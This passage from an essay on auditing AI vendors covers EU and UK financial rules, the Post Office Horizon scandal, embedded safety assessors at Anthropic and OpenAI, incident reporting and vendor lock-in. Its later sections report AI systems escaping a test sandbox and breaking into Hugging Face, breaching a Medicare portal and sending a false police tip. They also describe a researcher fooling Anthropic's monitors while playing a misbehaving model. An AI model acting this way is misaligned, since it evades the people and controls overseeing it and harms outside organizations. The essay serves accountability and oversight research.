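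The audit may also cost too much. If an audit costs $60,000 and there is a one-in-four chance of one each year, the average cost is $15,000 a year. The vendor's testing reduces the total cost of accidents and precautions by only $10,000 a year, so the audit would cost more than it saved. But if 50 utilities use the same agent and share the audit, each pays an average of $300 a year. This is the main argument for pooled audits, in which several customers appoint one team. A pooled audit suits a product that all of them use in the same form, but it won't reveal that one utility has given its agent reckless permissions.

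### Banks in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The law firm Bird & Bird's *DORA some insights on contractual clauses in agreements between financial entities* explains that a financial firm remains responsible for meeting its obligations, whatever it outsources. DORA also prescribes much of the contract with the provider, which gives the firm leverage it might not otherwise have in a negotiation.

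If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, anyone it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may also copy relevant documents on site that are critical to the supplier's operations. The supplier must report any development that might materially affect its ability to provide the service as agreed, which could include a model update that makes an agent less accurate. After an incident, the supplier must help the firm at no extra cost or at a price fixed in advance.

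Suppliers can soften the first of these terms. A question published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, calls the word "unrestricted" "very troublesome", and DORA lets the two sides agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. Thousands of customers may share one hosted model, so developers will probably rely on this exception often. A bank could reasonably accept a test copy and a change history instead of a site visit, but it would learn much less from a certificate alone.

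DORA addresses lack of expertise more directly than most laws. A firm must decide in advance how often to audit and what to examine. For technically complex services, it must verify that its auditors have the right skills, whether they are its own staff, outsiders or "a pool of auditors". The smallest firms can agree to leave inspection to an independent third party and request information from it at any time.

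The contract binds only the direct supplier, but audit rights can extend to subcontractors. A supplementary EU regulation from 2025 requires suppliers to obtain the same audit rights from subcontractors that support a critical or important function. A bank should therefore have a way to audit the model developer behind its integrator if its agent approves payments, but probably not if the agent drafts advertisements.

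EU regulators can also supervise a supplier directly if they designate it critical. They consider how much damage its failure would cause, how important its customers are, and how hard it would be to replace. A lead overseer can then inspect the supplier, make recommendations and impose daily penalties if it withholds information. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

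### Critical third parties in Britain

Britain made its first designations in July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can gather information from these firms, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. Banks remain responsible for the risks their suppliers create.

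The four suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. But the regime covers only their systemic services to the financial sector. A model a bank rents through one of these clouds might fall outside it, and a model it rents directly from a developer certainly does for now. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud providers, Financial Institutions News (2026) reports. The government can designate more firms later.

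Direct supervision of vendors by regulators helps banks that could never inspect Microsoft on their own. But the British and European regimes mainly cover services that stop working, which is a weakness when an AI system keeps running and acts wrongly. An agent that wrongly disconnects a clinic is still running, so its vendor could report perfect availability for that month.

### Guidance for US banks and for industrial systems

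US bank regulators rely more on guidance. In 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance stating that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility. It suggests that banks negotiate rights to audit suppliers and require them to fix problems, consider access to subcontractors, and share the work with other banks where that makes sense. A bank that can't get these terms is supposed to decide whether it can accept the risk. Regulators can also examine some suppliers directly under the Bank Service Company Act.

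In earlier guidance, issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built. The agencies recognized that vendors might keep code secret, and expected banks to ask for test results, check the model against their own outcomes and plan in case the vendor disappeared. This is sensible advice for a deployer with black-box access, but it predates language models, and outcomes are much easier to check for a credit score than for an agent that rarely performs the same series of actions twice.

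In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. These are the sector rules closest to the utility's situation. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to ask vendors where a product contains AI, what components it depends on and whether the operator can switch the AI off. A utility can put these requests in its tender, but the principles are not binding and don't oblige any vendor to answer.

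### Clauses for public buyers

A public utility might also borrow its terms from government procurement. In the EU, a network of public buyers supported by the Commission revised its model clauses for AI in 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses let the public body audit the supplier's compliance and require the supplier to help explain individual decisions, which would help the utility answer a clinic that asks why it lost power. The clauses are voluntary, though, and bind only the supplier that signs. If the integrator can't explain the model, the utility has a claim for breach of contract but still can't tell the clinic why its power was cut.

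In April 2025, the White House budget office instructed US federal agencies to write AI contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and require the vendor to notify them before adding new AI features. Under a December 2025 memo on language models, agencies should also ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, documents describing the model or system, and a way to report bad outputs. The memo discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights. For most agencies, getting the documents and a reporting channel instead of the weights is probably a good trade.

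Neither memo creates a contract between an agency and the model developer behind an integrator. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, the federal government's central buyer, proposed a clause that would make a contractor responsible for the compliance of the firms whose AI it uses. This would give the integrator a strong reason to get information from the developer, but a small integrator may sign without it and hope the developer complies.

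### Whether buyers use their rights

There is little public evidence of how audit rights work in practice, mainly because audit reports are confidential. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a group of European banks, insurers and exchanges, has jointly audited large cloud providers, so buyers do use these rights when they can share the cost. Outsiders can't tell how serious the findings were or whether the providers fixed them.

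Even large buyers sometimes sign weak terms. In 2020, the European Data Protection Supervisor examined the EU institutions' agreement with Microsoft and criticized the lack of meaningful audit rights and of control over subcontractors. The best public record comes from the Horizon scandal, because an inquiry forced the Post Office and its vendor to disclose decades of documents. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, but the Post Office depended on records that only the vendor could retrieve.

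### What the Post Office could ask of Fujitsu

The Horizon software has recorded transactions in Post Office branches since 1999. When it showed shortfalls, the Post Office generally demanded the money from subpostmasters, the independent contractors who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. Hundreds were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). In December 2019, the High Court ruled that software faults could create false shortfalls, and identified 29 bugs, errors and defects.

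The Post Office had considerable rights on paper. Patterson (2024) explains in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* that the contract always required Fujitsu to keep a record of all transactions and events that nobody could alter or delete, and that could support prosecutions. Patterson, a Fujitsu director, spoke for the company and drew mostly on its documents. The two companies also met every month to review performance, but the figures came from reports Fujitsu had prepared.

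*Fourth Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2024) describes how the contract required Fujitsu to pay the Post Office for poor service. After about 55,000 card payments and phone top-ups failed in February 2006, Fujitsu credited the Post Office with £162,760, or roughly £3 per failure. Under Fujitsu's procedures, the companies also agreed compensation each month for missing or erroneous transactions. In November 2000, they confirmed £27,900 for one quarter's incidents. People at both companies therefore had regular evidence that Horizon's records could be wrong, while courts were hearing that subpostmasters had taken money.

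### Rationed audit data

To see the original transaction records, the Post Office had to send Fujitsu an audit record query (ARQ). Fujitsu staff extracted the data, copied it to a disc and posted it. The contract included a fixed number of queries. An internal Fujitsu email, *New Charegable Horizon CP for agreement to Impact* (Denham, 2009), gives an allowance of 100 for banking and card account products and a charge of about £187 for each extra query. *Audit Record Requests (Increase In Limits)* (Simpson, 2008) shows that in 2008, when the arrangement was at least four years old, a Post Office employee was trying to find a copy of the contract that covered such queries.

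By 2024, the Post Office had an allowance of 720 queries a year to Fujitsu, and each extra query cost £225, according to the Post Office's *Letter from BSFf to Inquiry relating to process of making ARQ request* (2024). With about 11,500 branches, that was one query a year for every 16 branches. The Post Office could see the latest 12 months of data without asking Fujitsu, but replies to queries usually took two to six weeks. It typically exceeded the allowance, largely because it needed old data to assess compensation claims. Fujitsu later refunded the charges for extra queries made between July 2020 and December 2023, and agreed not to charge for those relating to the main compensation scheme.

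The Post Office probably didn't look harder because it didn't expect to bear the loss. If Horizon showed £10,000 missing, the Post Office could recover that amount from the subpostmaster without investigating Horizon. The £225 charge can't fully explain its inaction, because the charge is trivial compared with the harm of a wrongful conviction. The subpostmaster had a strong reason to investigate but no contract with Fujitsu. English courts also presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't, and the evidence was in Fujitsu's archive.

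Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office sued over shortfalls at his branch, received a spreadsheet extracted from Fujitsu's audit archive. When the inquiry asked whether such data was enough for a subpostmaster to tell if Horizon was working, Patterson replied that Fujitsu could not confirm that it was enough. Most of the original records for Castleton's branch no longer exist. Fujitsu kept audit data for 18 months until 2004. It then kept the data for seven years, until it suspended deletion in 2014. The AI Act's minimum retention period for a deployer's logs is six months, a third of Fujitsu's original period.

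Fujitsu also supplied incomplete data for two branches in 2003 because of an operator's mistake. A Fujitsu analyst had given a witness statement about one branch's data. Fujitsu has identified about 2,400 requests for data since November 2002, but says it hasn't been able to check the reliability of the data it supplied for each.

### An audit with the customer as observer

In 2001, a query showed that six days of records from August 2000 were missing. Tapes at both data centers had failed, and a courier then lost one of them. Fujitsu had not known about the gap because it found unreadable tapes only when it tried to read them. It admitted it had delayed telling the Post Office while it tried to recover the data "without raising undue concern". Backups reduced the gap to less than a day.

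That October, three Fujitsu employees audited the data centers while an auditor from the Post Office's parent company observed. The observer wrote a summary for senior Post Office managers and the outside accountants, Ernst & Young. Fujitsu raised concerns about the summary. The parties also seem to have disputed who could read the report, which is why a confidentiality term needs to settle this beforehand. The Post Office argued that the lost data entitled it to end the contract. It settled for £150,000 and changes to how Fujitsu stored data.

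### Remote access

For years, the Post Office assured subpostmasters and the public that nobody could change branch accounts remotely. The High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could do so without the subpostmaster's knowledge. This mattered in criminal trials because someone else could have made the entries for which the defendant was blamed.

Former members of Fujitsu's support team told the inquiry that staff could bypass the documented procedures for this access undetected, that the system did not always record what they did, and that their mistakes could affect a branch's financial data. Outside auditors raised concerns about such access in 2011, 2012 and 2017, according to Patterson. Fujitsu stopped granting one powerful form of access by default only in October 2016. The Post Office began requesting weekly reports of access to its branch counter systems in 2022.

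The audits had therefore found a real weakness, but there was no deadline for fixing it and no duty to tell the people it affected. The equivalent for an AI agent would be an auditor reporting that the integrator's staff can change standing instructions without leaving a record, while the clinic's lawyer never sees the report.

In August 2020, after losing in court, the Post Office asked Fujitsu for an audit of Horizon, and the two companies agreed that Fujitsu would write it. Early the next year, Fujitsu delivered six reports on its own working practices, including one on the 29 defects the judge had identified. The reports may have been useful, but they were not an independent audit, because Fujitsu was describing its own work. Similarly, when a customer asks to inspect an AI vendor's testing and the vendor offers a summary instead, the customer gets the vendor's own account rather than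 an independent audit.

### What the inquiry has found

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the national launch that Horizon could produce false data. It also found that people at the Post Office, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version could make errors. The second version, introduced in 2010, sometimes showed gains and losses that did not exist. Employees of both companies knew this too, according to the volume's *Introduction*.

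The inquiry has yet to publish five volumes, and people and organizations facing criticism can respond first (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The judge's detailed conclusions about who concealed what, and why, may therefore still change.

Compensation had passed £1.7 billion by October 2026, Lloyd reported in *Post Office scandal* (2026), and public funds have paid for it. Fujitsu, the vendor that held the records, has so far borne very little of the loss. Fujitsu (2025) apologized and said it was discussing a contribution with the government, but in June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging it to make an interim payment immediately.

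### Inspection without expertise

The Post Office had far more money and technical staff than the utility, so expertise alone would not have been enough. The Post Office also needed a reason to investigate and a duty to act on what it found. A utility that must compensate a wrongly disconnected clinic has a stronger reason to investigate than the Post Office had, but it may not know what to ask.

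*Managing the AI Future* (Aqrawi-Whitcomb, 2026) advises public bodies that work under financial pressure or the threat of attack to settle this before signing, arguing that they lose their leverage once a system is part of payroll or electricity supply. It recommends that they ask for a description of the data and its known limitations, a log of decisions, a named person who can pause or reverse them, and a plan for working when data or connections fail. Longer lists could exclude local firms and produce paperwork that nobody uses. The claim about leverage is slightly too strong, since the Post Office won changes to data storage more than three years into its contract, although these cost Fujitsu only £150,000, a small sum for the company.

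A general right to inspect the model is of little use to the utility unless it can share a specialist with other buyers or use an independent auditor whose report it can understand. Specific rights to records are more useful because they let a billing manager ask which version was running on a given day, who changed its instructions, and whether another utility has reported the same mistake. If the contract requires an answer within five days, the manager can tell whether the vendor has met the deadline without any technical expertise.

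## Outside assessors and incident reports in place of inspection

The utility can't learn from version records how often the underlying model deceives people or ignores limits. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors study such questions inside their companies, using records that no ordinary customer can demand. The assessors' findings are worth reading, but they concern the developer's models and safety practices, not any customer's agent. A deployer also can't count on a quick warning when a model causes harm elsewhere. The Australian government did not learn for about three months that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its data portals.

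### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

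Anthropic had broader redaction rights over one METR study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

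### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each assessment.

| Assessor | What it examines | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | The public, in two reports |
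| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The public, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | The public, for released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's access at OpenAI is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

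Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI can decline, but Transluce will publish what OpenAI declined. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

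In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

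*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also let it ask them to delay publication while it fixes a problem. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, and Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* likewise gives developers advance notice of serious security flaws. But the notice goes to the developer, so a utility could run the flawed model for weeks without knowing that anyone had found the problem.

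### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The developers chose all of these assessors, and OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. Money is less of a concern, because METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and office space.

This may not last as the work grows. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding independent assessors. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models it evaluates.

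*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these staff members, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time.

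The point about authority is the strongest, because a statute gives bank examiners their access, while METR depends on Anthropic's permission. The point about independence is less convincing, because METR has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic.

### METR's review of the risk report

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

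The METR reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains examples withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had already tested the monitoring directly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. A real model would have found this much harder, because Anthropic can monitor a model's written reasoning, and monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

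The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal report. The reviewers did not have the access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The public version of the same risk report was also more reassuring about the pace of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly said that AI had sped up research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Privately, its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and it thought a larger one plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

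A deployer that reads only the public version should therefore treat it as a favorable account. Two examples from one report don't prove a pattern, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the evidence, but the deployer can't judge those reasons. It can read the assessor's statement about redactions before the conclusions. If the assessor's opinion depends on evidence outsiders can't see, the deployer has to take a finding of "low risk" on trust.

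Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can judge the assessors. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify. A utility with no specialists could not analyze the evidence itself, but it would benefit from a university's analysis.

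### Why a model review doesn't certify a deployment

METR asked whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, but the utility needs to know whether its agent will cut off a clinic that has paid its bill. All of METR's conclusions could be correct even if the agent wrongly disconnected one customer in 10,000.

The review also leaves out most of what surrounds the model at the utility, including the integrator's standing instructions, the billing data and the permission to issue orders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo was seeking embedded evaluation work when it wrote this, but the argument is sound and applies equally at a customer's site.

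Reviews also go out of date. Anthropic's report covered the models it had on 15 July 2026, and the company has released more capable ones since. A conclusion that rests mainly on what models can't yet do needs checking again when they improve. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than a single review when a model is released.

### Whether a deployer can rely on a review in court

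A favorable review could help the utility show that it chose its vendor carefully, but it would not show that the utility supervised its own agent, which is what a court or regulator would ask about after the clinic lost power.

Suing the assessor over a careless review would be harder still. In *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who had relied on the published accounts to buy its shares. US courts generally limit such claims to people the author meant to guide, or a similarly narrow group. METR has no contract with the utility, and its review addressed a different question.

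The utility could ask its integrator to commission a review of the finished agent and get a letter from the assessor agreeing that the utility may rely on the review. Accountants already write such letters, usually with a liability cap. The letter would at least give the utility someone to question if the review proved wrong.

### Assurance levels and certificates

Most buyers can't tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers among them.

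The levels indicate how thoroughly someone examined the model, not how safe it is. They are still useful because a procurement officer could ask for "level 2 or above" without understanding the tests. But a high level for the model developer would give no information about a small integrator's product.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set safety goals and license private bodies to regulate AI companies. Each company would have to hire one of these bodies. This would bring in expertise that governments lack. Companies might choose the most lenient body, so the government would have to check results and be willing to withdraw licenses.

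Organizations can already have their AI management systems certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 that covers areas including policies, risk assessments and assigned responsibilities. An auditor can confirm all of these without testing whether an agent misreads bills.

The German certification body TÜV Rheinland certified the French company PIP's quality system for breast implants, but PIP secretly filled many of the implants with industrial silicone. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certification bodies had no general duty to examine the products or make surprise visits, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. French courts later held TÜV liable to some of the women who had received the implants. A certifier can therefore be liable to people a product injures, but the women needed years of litigation to establish this.

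### Certificates as a shield from liability

Some proposals would protect certified vendors from lawsuits. The first version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers a defense to some injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their model. Critics object that a vendor would then buy the easiest certificate and stop looking for other dangers.

In the earlier worked example, suppose a $5,000 certificate freed the vendor from liability, and the certifier didn't check for the $20,000 of testing on unusual accounts. The vendor would buy the certificate and skip the tests. The utility would run its blocking program because it now bore the loss, and the yearly cost would be $65,000, compared with $50,000 under the rule that worked.

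Supporters can reply that few vendors will volunteer for a demanding audit if they get nothing in return. Buyers and insurers could reward them, but small buyers have little influence over a large developer. Supporters can also reply that the certifier could require the missing tests. That would work for known dangers, but a certifier can't require a test for a failure that nobody has thought of, and the vendor is most likely to discover such a failure.

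A better compromise is to treat the certificate as evidence of care that a claimant can challenge. If the failure was outside what the certifier examined, or the vendor had concealed earlier incidents, the certificate should carry no weight. The vendor would still have a reason to investigate, and the auditor's records would help a court decide whether it had done so. But vendors would get less protection, so fewer might take part unless the law required it.

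### How long affected organizations waited

Even a good assessment will miss some failures, so deployers also depend on reports of harm elsewhere. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

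In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the affected organization could learn of it | Approximate delay |
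|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system during a hacking test | January | After Anthropic found it in August | 7 months |
| An OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal | June | September | 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip | July | September | 2 months |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself | OpenAI identified its models days later |

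Some of this delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins missed some records. Anthropic discovered the January incident while gathering records to share with METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Outside assessment can therefore help before the assessor reaches a conclusion, because a company preparing for it may recheck its own records.

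The longer a developer waits to warn customers about a fault, the more failures they experience. If a fault affects one action in 10,000 and the developer warns customers 90 days after discovering it, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day will make about 90 more mistakes in the meantime.

### What vendors have to report

Most incident-reporting laws send the information to a government office. Only a few require a vendor to tell its customers.

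| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovery |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developer | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents in high-risk systems | Provider | Market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days, but 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
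| EU AI Act, high-risk systems that break the rules | Provider | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | No fixed number of days |
| EU data protection law | A vendor that processes personal data for a customer and suffers a breach | The customer | Without undue delay |

The measures in the third and fourth rows won't help the utility until the high-risk rules apply. Data protection law already gives customers a right to be warned of a data breach, but a wrongful disconnection usually doesn't involve one.

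An outside victim has even less protection. Data breach laws generally make the organization that held the data responsible for reporting a breach. That organization can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, and the developer whose agent broke in may be the only one that knows.

A deployer can fill part of this gap by contract. The utility could require its integrator to report any serious failure involving the model version the utility uses, including failures at other customers, within five days of learning of it. The integrator would need a matching promise from the model developer, and a small integrator may not get one.

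### Hugging Face and California's law

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

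California has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" since 1 January 2026, but the law did not require OpenAI to report this one. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A regulator might argue that a hacking test was not designed to make the model deceive OpenAI, but would also have to show that the behavior materially increased catastrophic risk.

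If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell the state, but not Hugging Face or the public. The 15-day deadline also runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that searches its records slowly can report seven months after the event and still comply. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but does not think the work is finished. Lowering the threshold for harm would make more incidents reportable, and a duty to warn affected organizations would give them a chance to respond.

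OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. In September, it published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, describes a letter in which fifteen state attorneys general demand that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful conduct, and stop such testing until it can show that the tests are safe. They argue that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, so the conduct may have been unlawful even though OpenAI had no duty to report it.

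### Assessors shared by small buyers and countries

Small buyers could jointly appoint their own assessor and share the cost, as in a pooled audit. Split among 20 utilities, the 1,000 hours needed to judge 30,000 test cases would be 50 hours each, provided they all ran the same version of the agent with the same instructions and tools.

Countries already share assessors for medicines. Since 2001, the World Health Organization has assessed selected medicines for quality, safety and effectiveness, and countries with few specialists use its findings. With the manufacturer's consent, it also gives participating national regulators its detailed assessment reports under a confidentiality agreement. Each regulator still makes its own decision, using much better evidence than the public gets.

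A similar body for AI could let an electricity regulator read the parts of an assessment that a vendor won't publish. Governments have taken a first step by forming an international network of AI testing institutes, which includes Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, and has run joint tests of agents. But the institutes mostly study models in general and have no right to inspect a particular integrator's product. A group of regulators could make access a condition of selling agents for critical work in any of their countries. A vendor that might ignore this demand from one small market would find it harder to ignore from twenty.

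## How dependence on a vendor weakens the deployer's position

The utility may have an audit right and a sound claim for the capped $100,000 but use neither because it depends too heavily on its vendor to risk a dispute. It is locked in because leaving would cost so much that the vendor has no reason to take a threat to leave seriously. Even a deployer on good terms with its vendor can suddenly lose access to a model. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer, and they stayed off for almost three weeks.

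### Hold-up and hidden cost-cutting

The economist Oliver Williamson explained why a buyer with many choices before signing a contract can have almost none afterwards. Ten integrators may compete for the utility's business, but once the utility has rebuilt its billing process around one integrator's agent, switching to any of the other nine means repeating that work. No contract covers every future event, so the two sides will have to renegotiate at some point. The vendor can then demand better terms because it knows how expensive leaving would be for the utility. Economists call this hold-up. The utility can also do this to a small integrator that built half its product for the utility, but it has little leverage over a large model developer, which would lose little if the utility left.

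*The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) analyzes contracts for public services that can't fully specify quality, with private prisons as the main example. Suppose effort *e* spent on cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but lowers the value of the service by *b*(*e*). The best level of effort for society is where the extra saving, minus the extra damage, equals the cost of the extra effort, or *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1. A private contractor keeps the saving and doesn't pay for the damage, so it keeps cutting until *c*′(*e*) = 1, which is too far. A government employee needs approval for changes and gets only part of the credit, so the employee cuts costs too little and has a weak incentive to improve the service.

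Contracting out is therefore riskiest where hidden cost-cutting can do serious damage and most attractive where new ideas matter, and both conditions apply to AI agents. In the earlier worked example, the vendor saves $20,000 a year by dropping tests that prevent $30,000 of expected harm, and the utility can't see that the tests are gone. The utility could never have built the model itself, but it can still keep some parts in-house, such as the program that blocks disconnection orders against clinics.

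### What leaving would cost

Suppose the utility now runs billing, repairs and customer service on one vendor's agents, and replacing them would cost $3 million. The amounts below are invented, but the items are realistic for an organization changing vendors.

| What the utility would have to pay for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rewriting instructions, tools and approval steps tuned to one model | $900,000 |
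| Repeating the tests, and running the old and new agents side by side | $700,000 |
| Training staff who know only the old product | $500,000 |
| Hiring people with skills the utility lost after outsourcing | $500,000 |
| Converting records and logs from the vendor's formats | $400,000 |

If the utility expects to use the replacement for five years, switching has to save it $600,000 a year to break even, ignoring discounting. The vendor can therefore make the utility worse off by up to $600,000 a year, through higher prices or lower quality, before switching becomes worthwhile. With discounting at 8%, the figure is about $751,000.

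Rapid progress in AI can raise or lower the amount a vendor can cost the deployer each year before switching becomes worthwhile. If the replacement will be obsolete in three years instead of five, the deployer has less time to recover the cost of switching, and that amount rises from $600,000 to $1,000,000 a year. But progress also produces better rivals. Over five years, a rival agent worth $250,000 a year more than the present one would lower the amount from $600,000 to $350,000 a year.

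We can use the same numbers to see why a deployer may not enforce its rights. Suppose the utility is certain to win its $100,000 claim and pays nothing for lawyers. Even then, suing is worthwhile only if the chance that the dispute ends the relationship is below one in 30. The utility can do this calculation itself, so the vendor doesn't have to threaten it.

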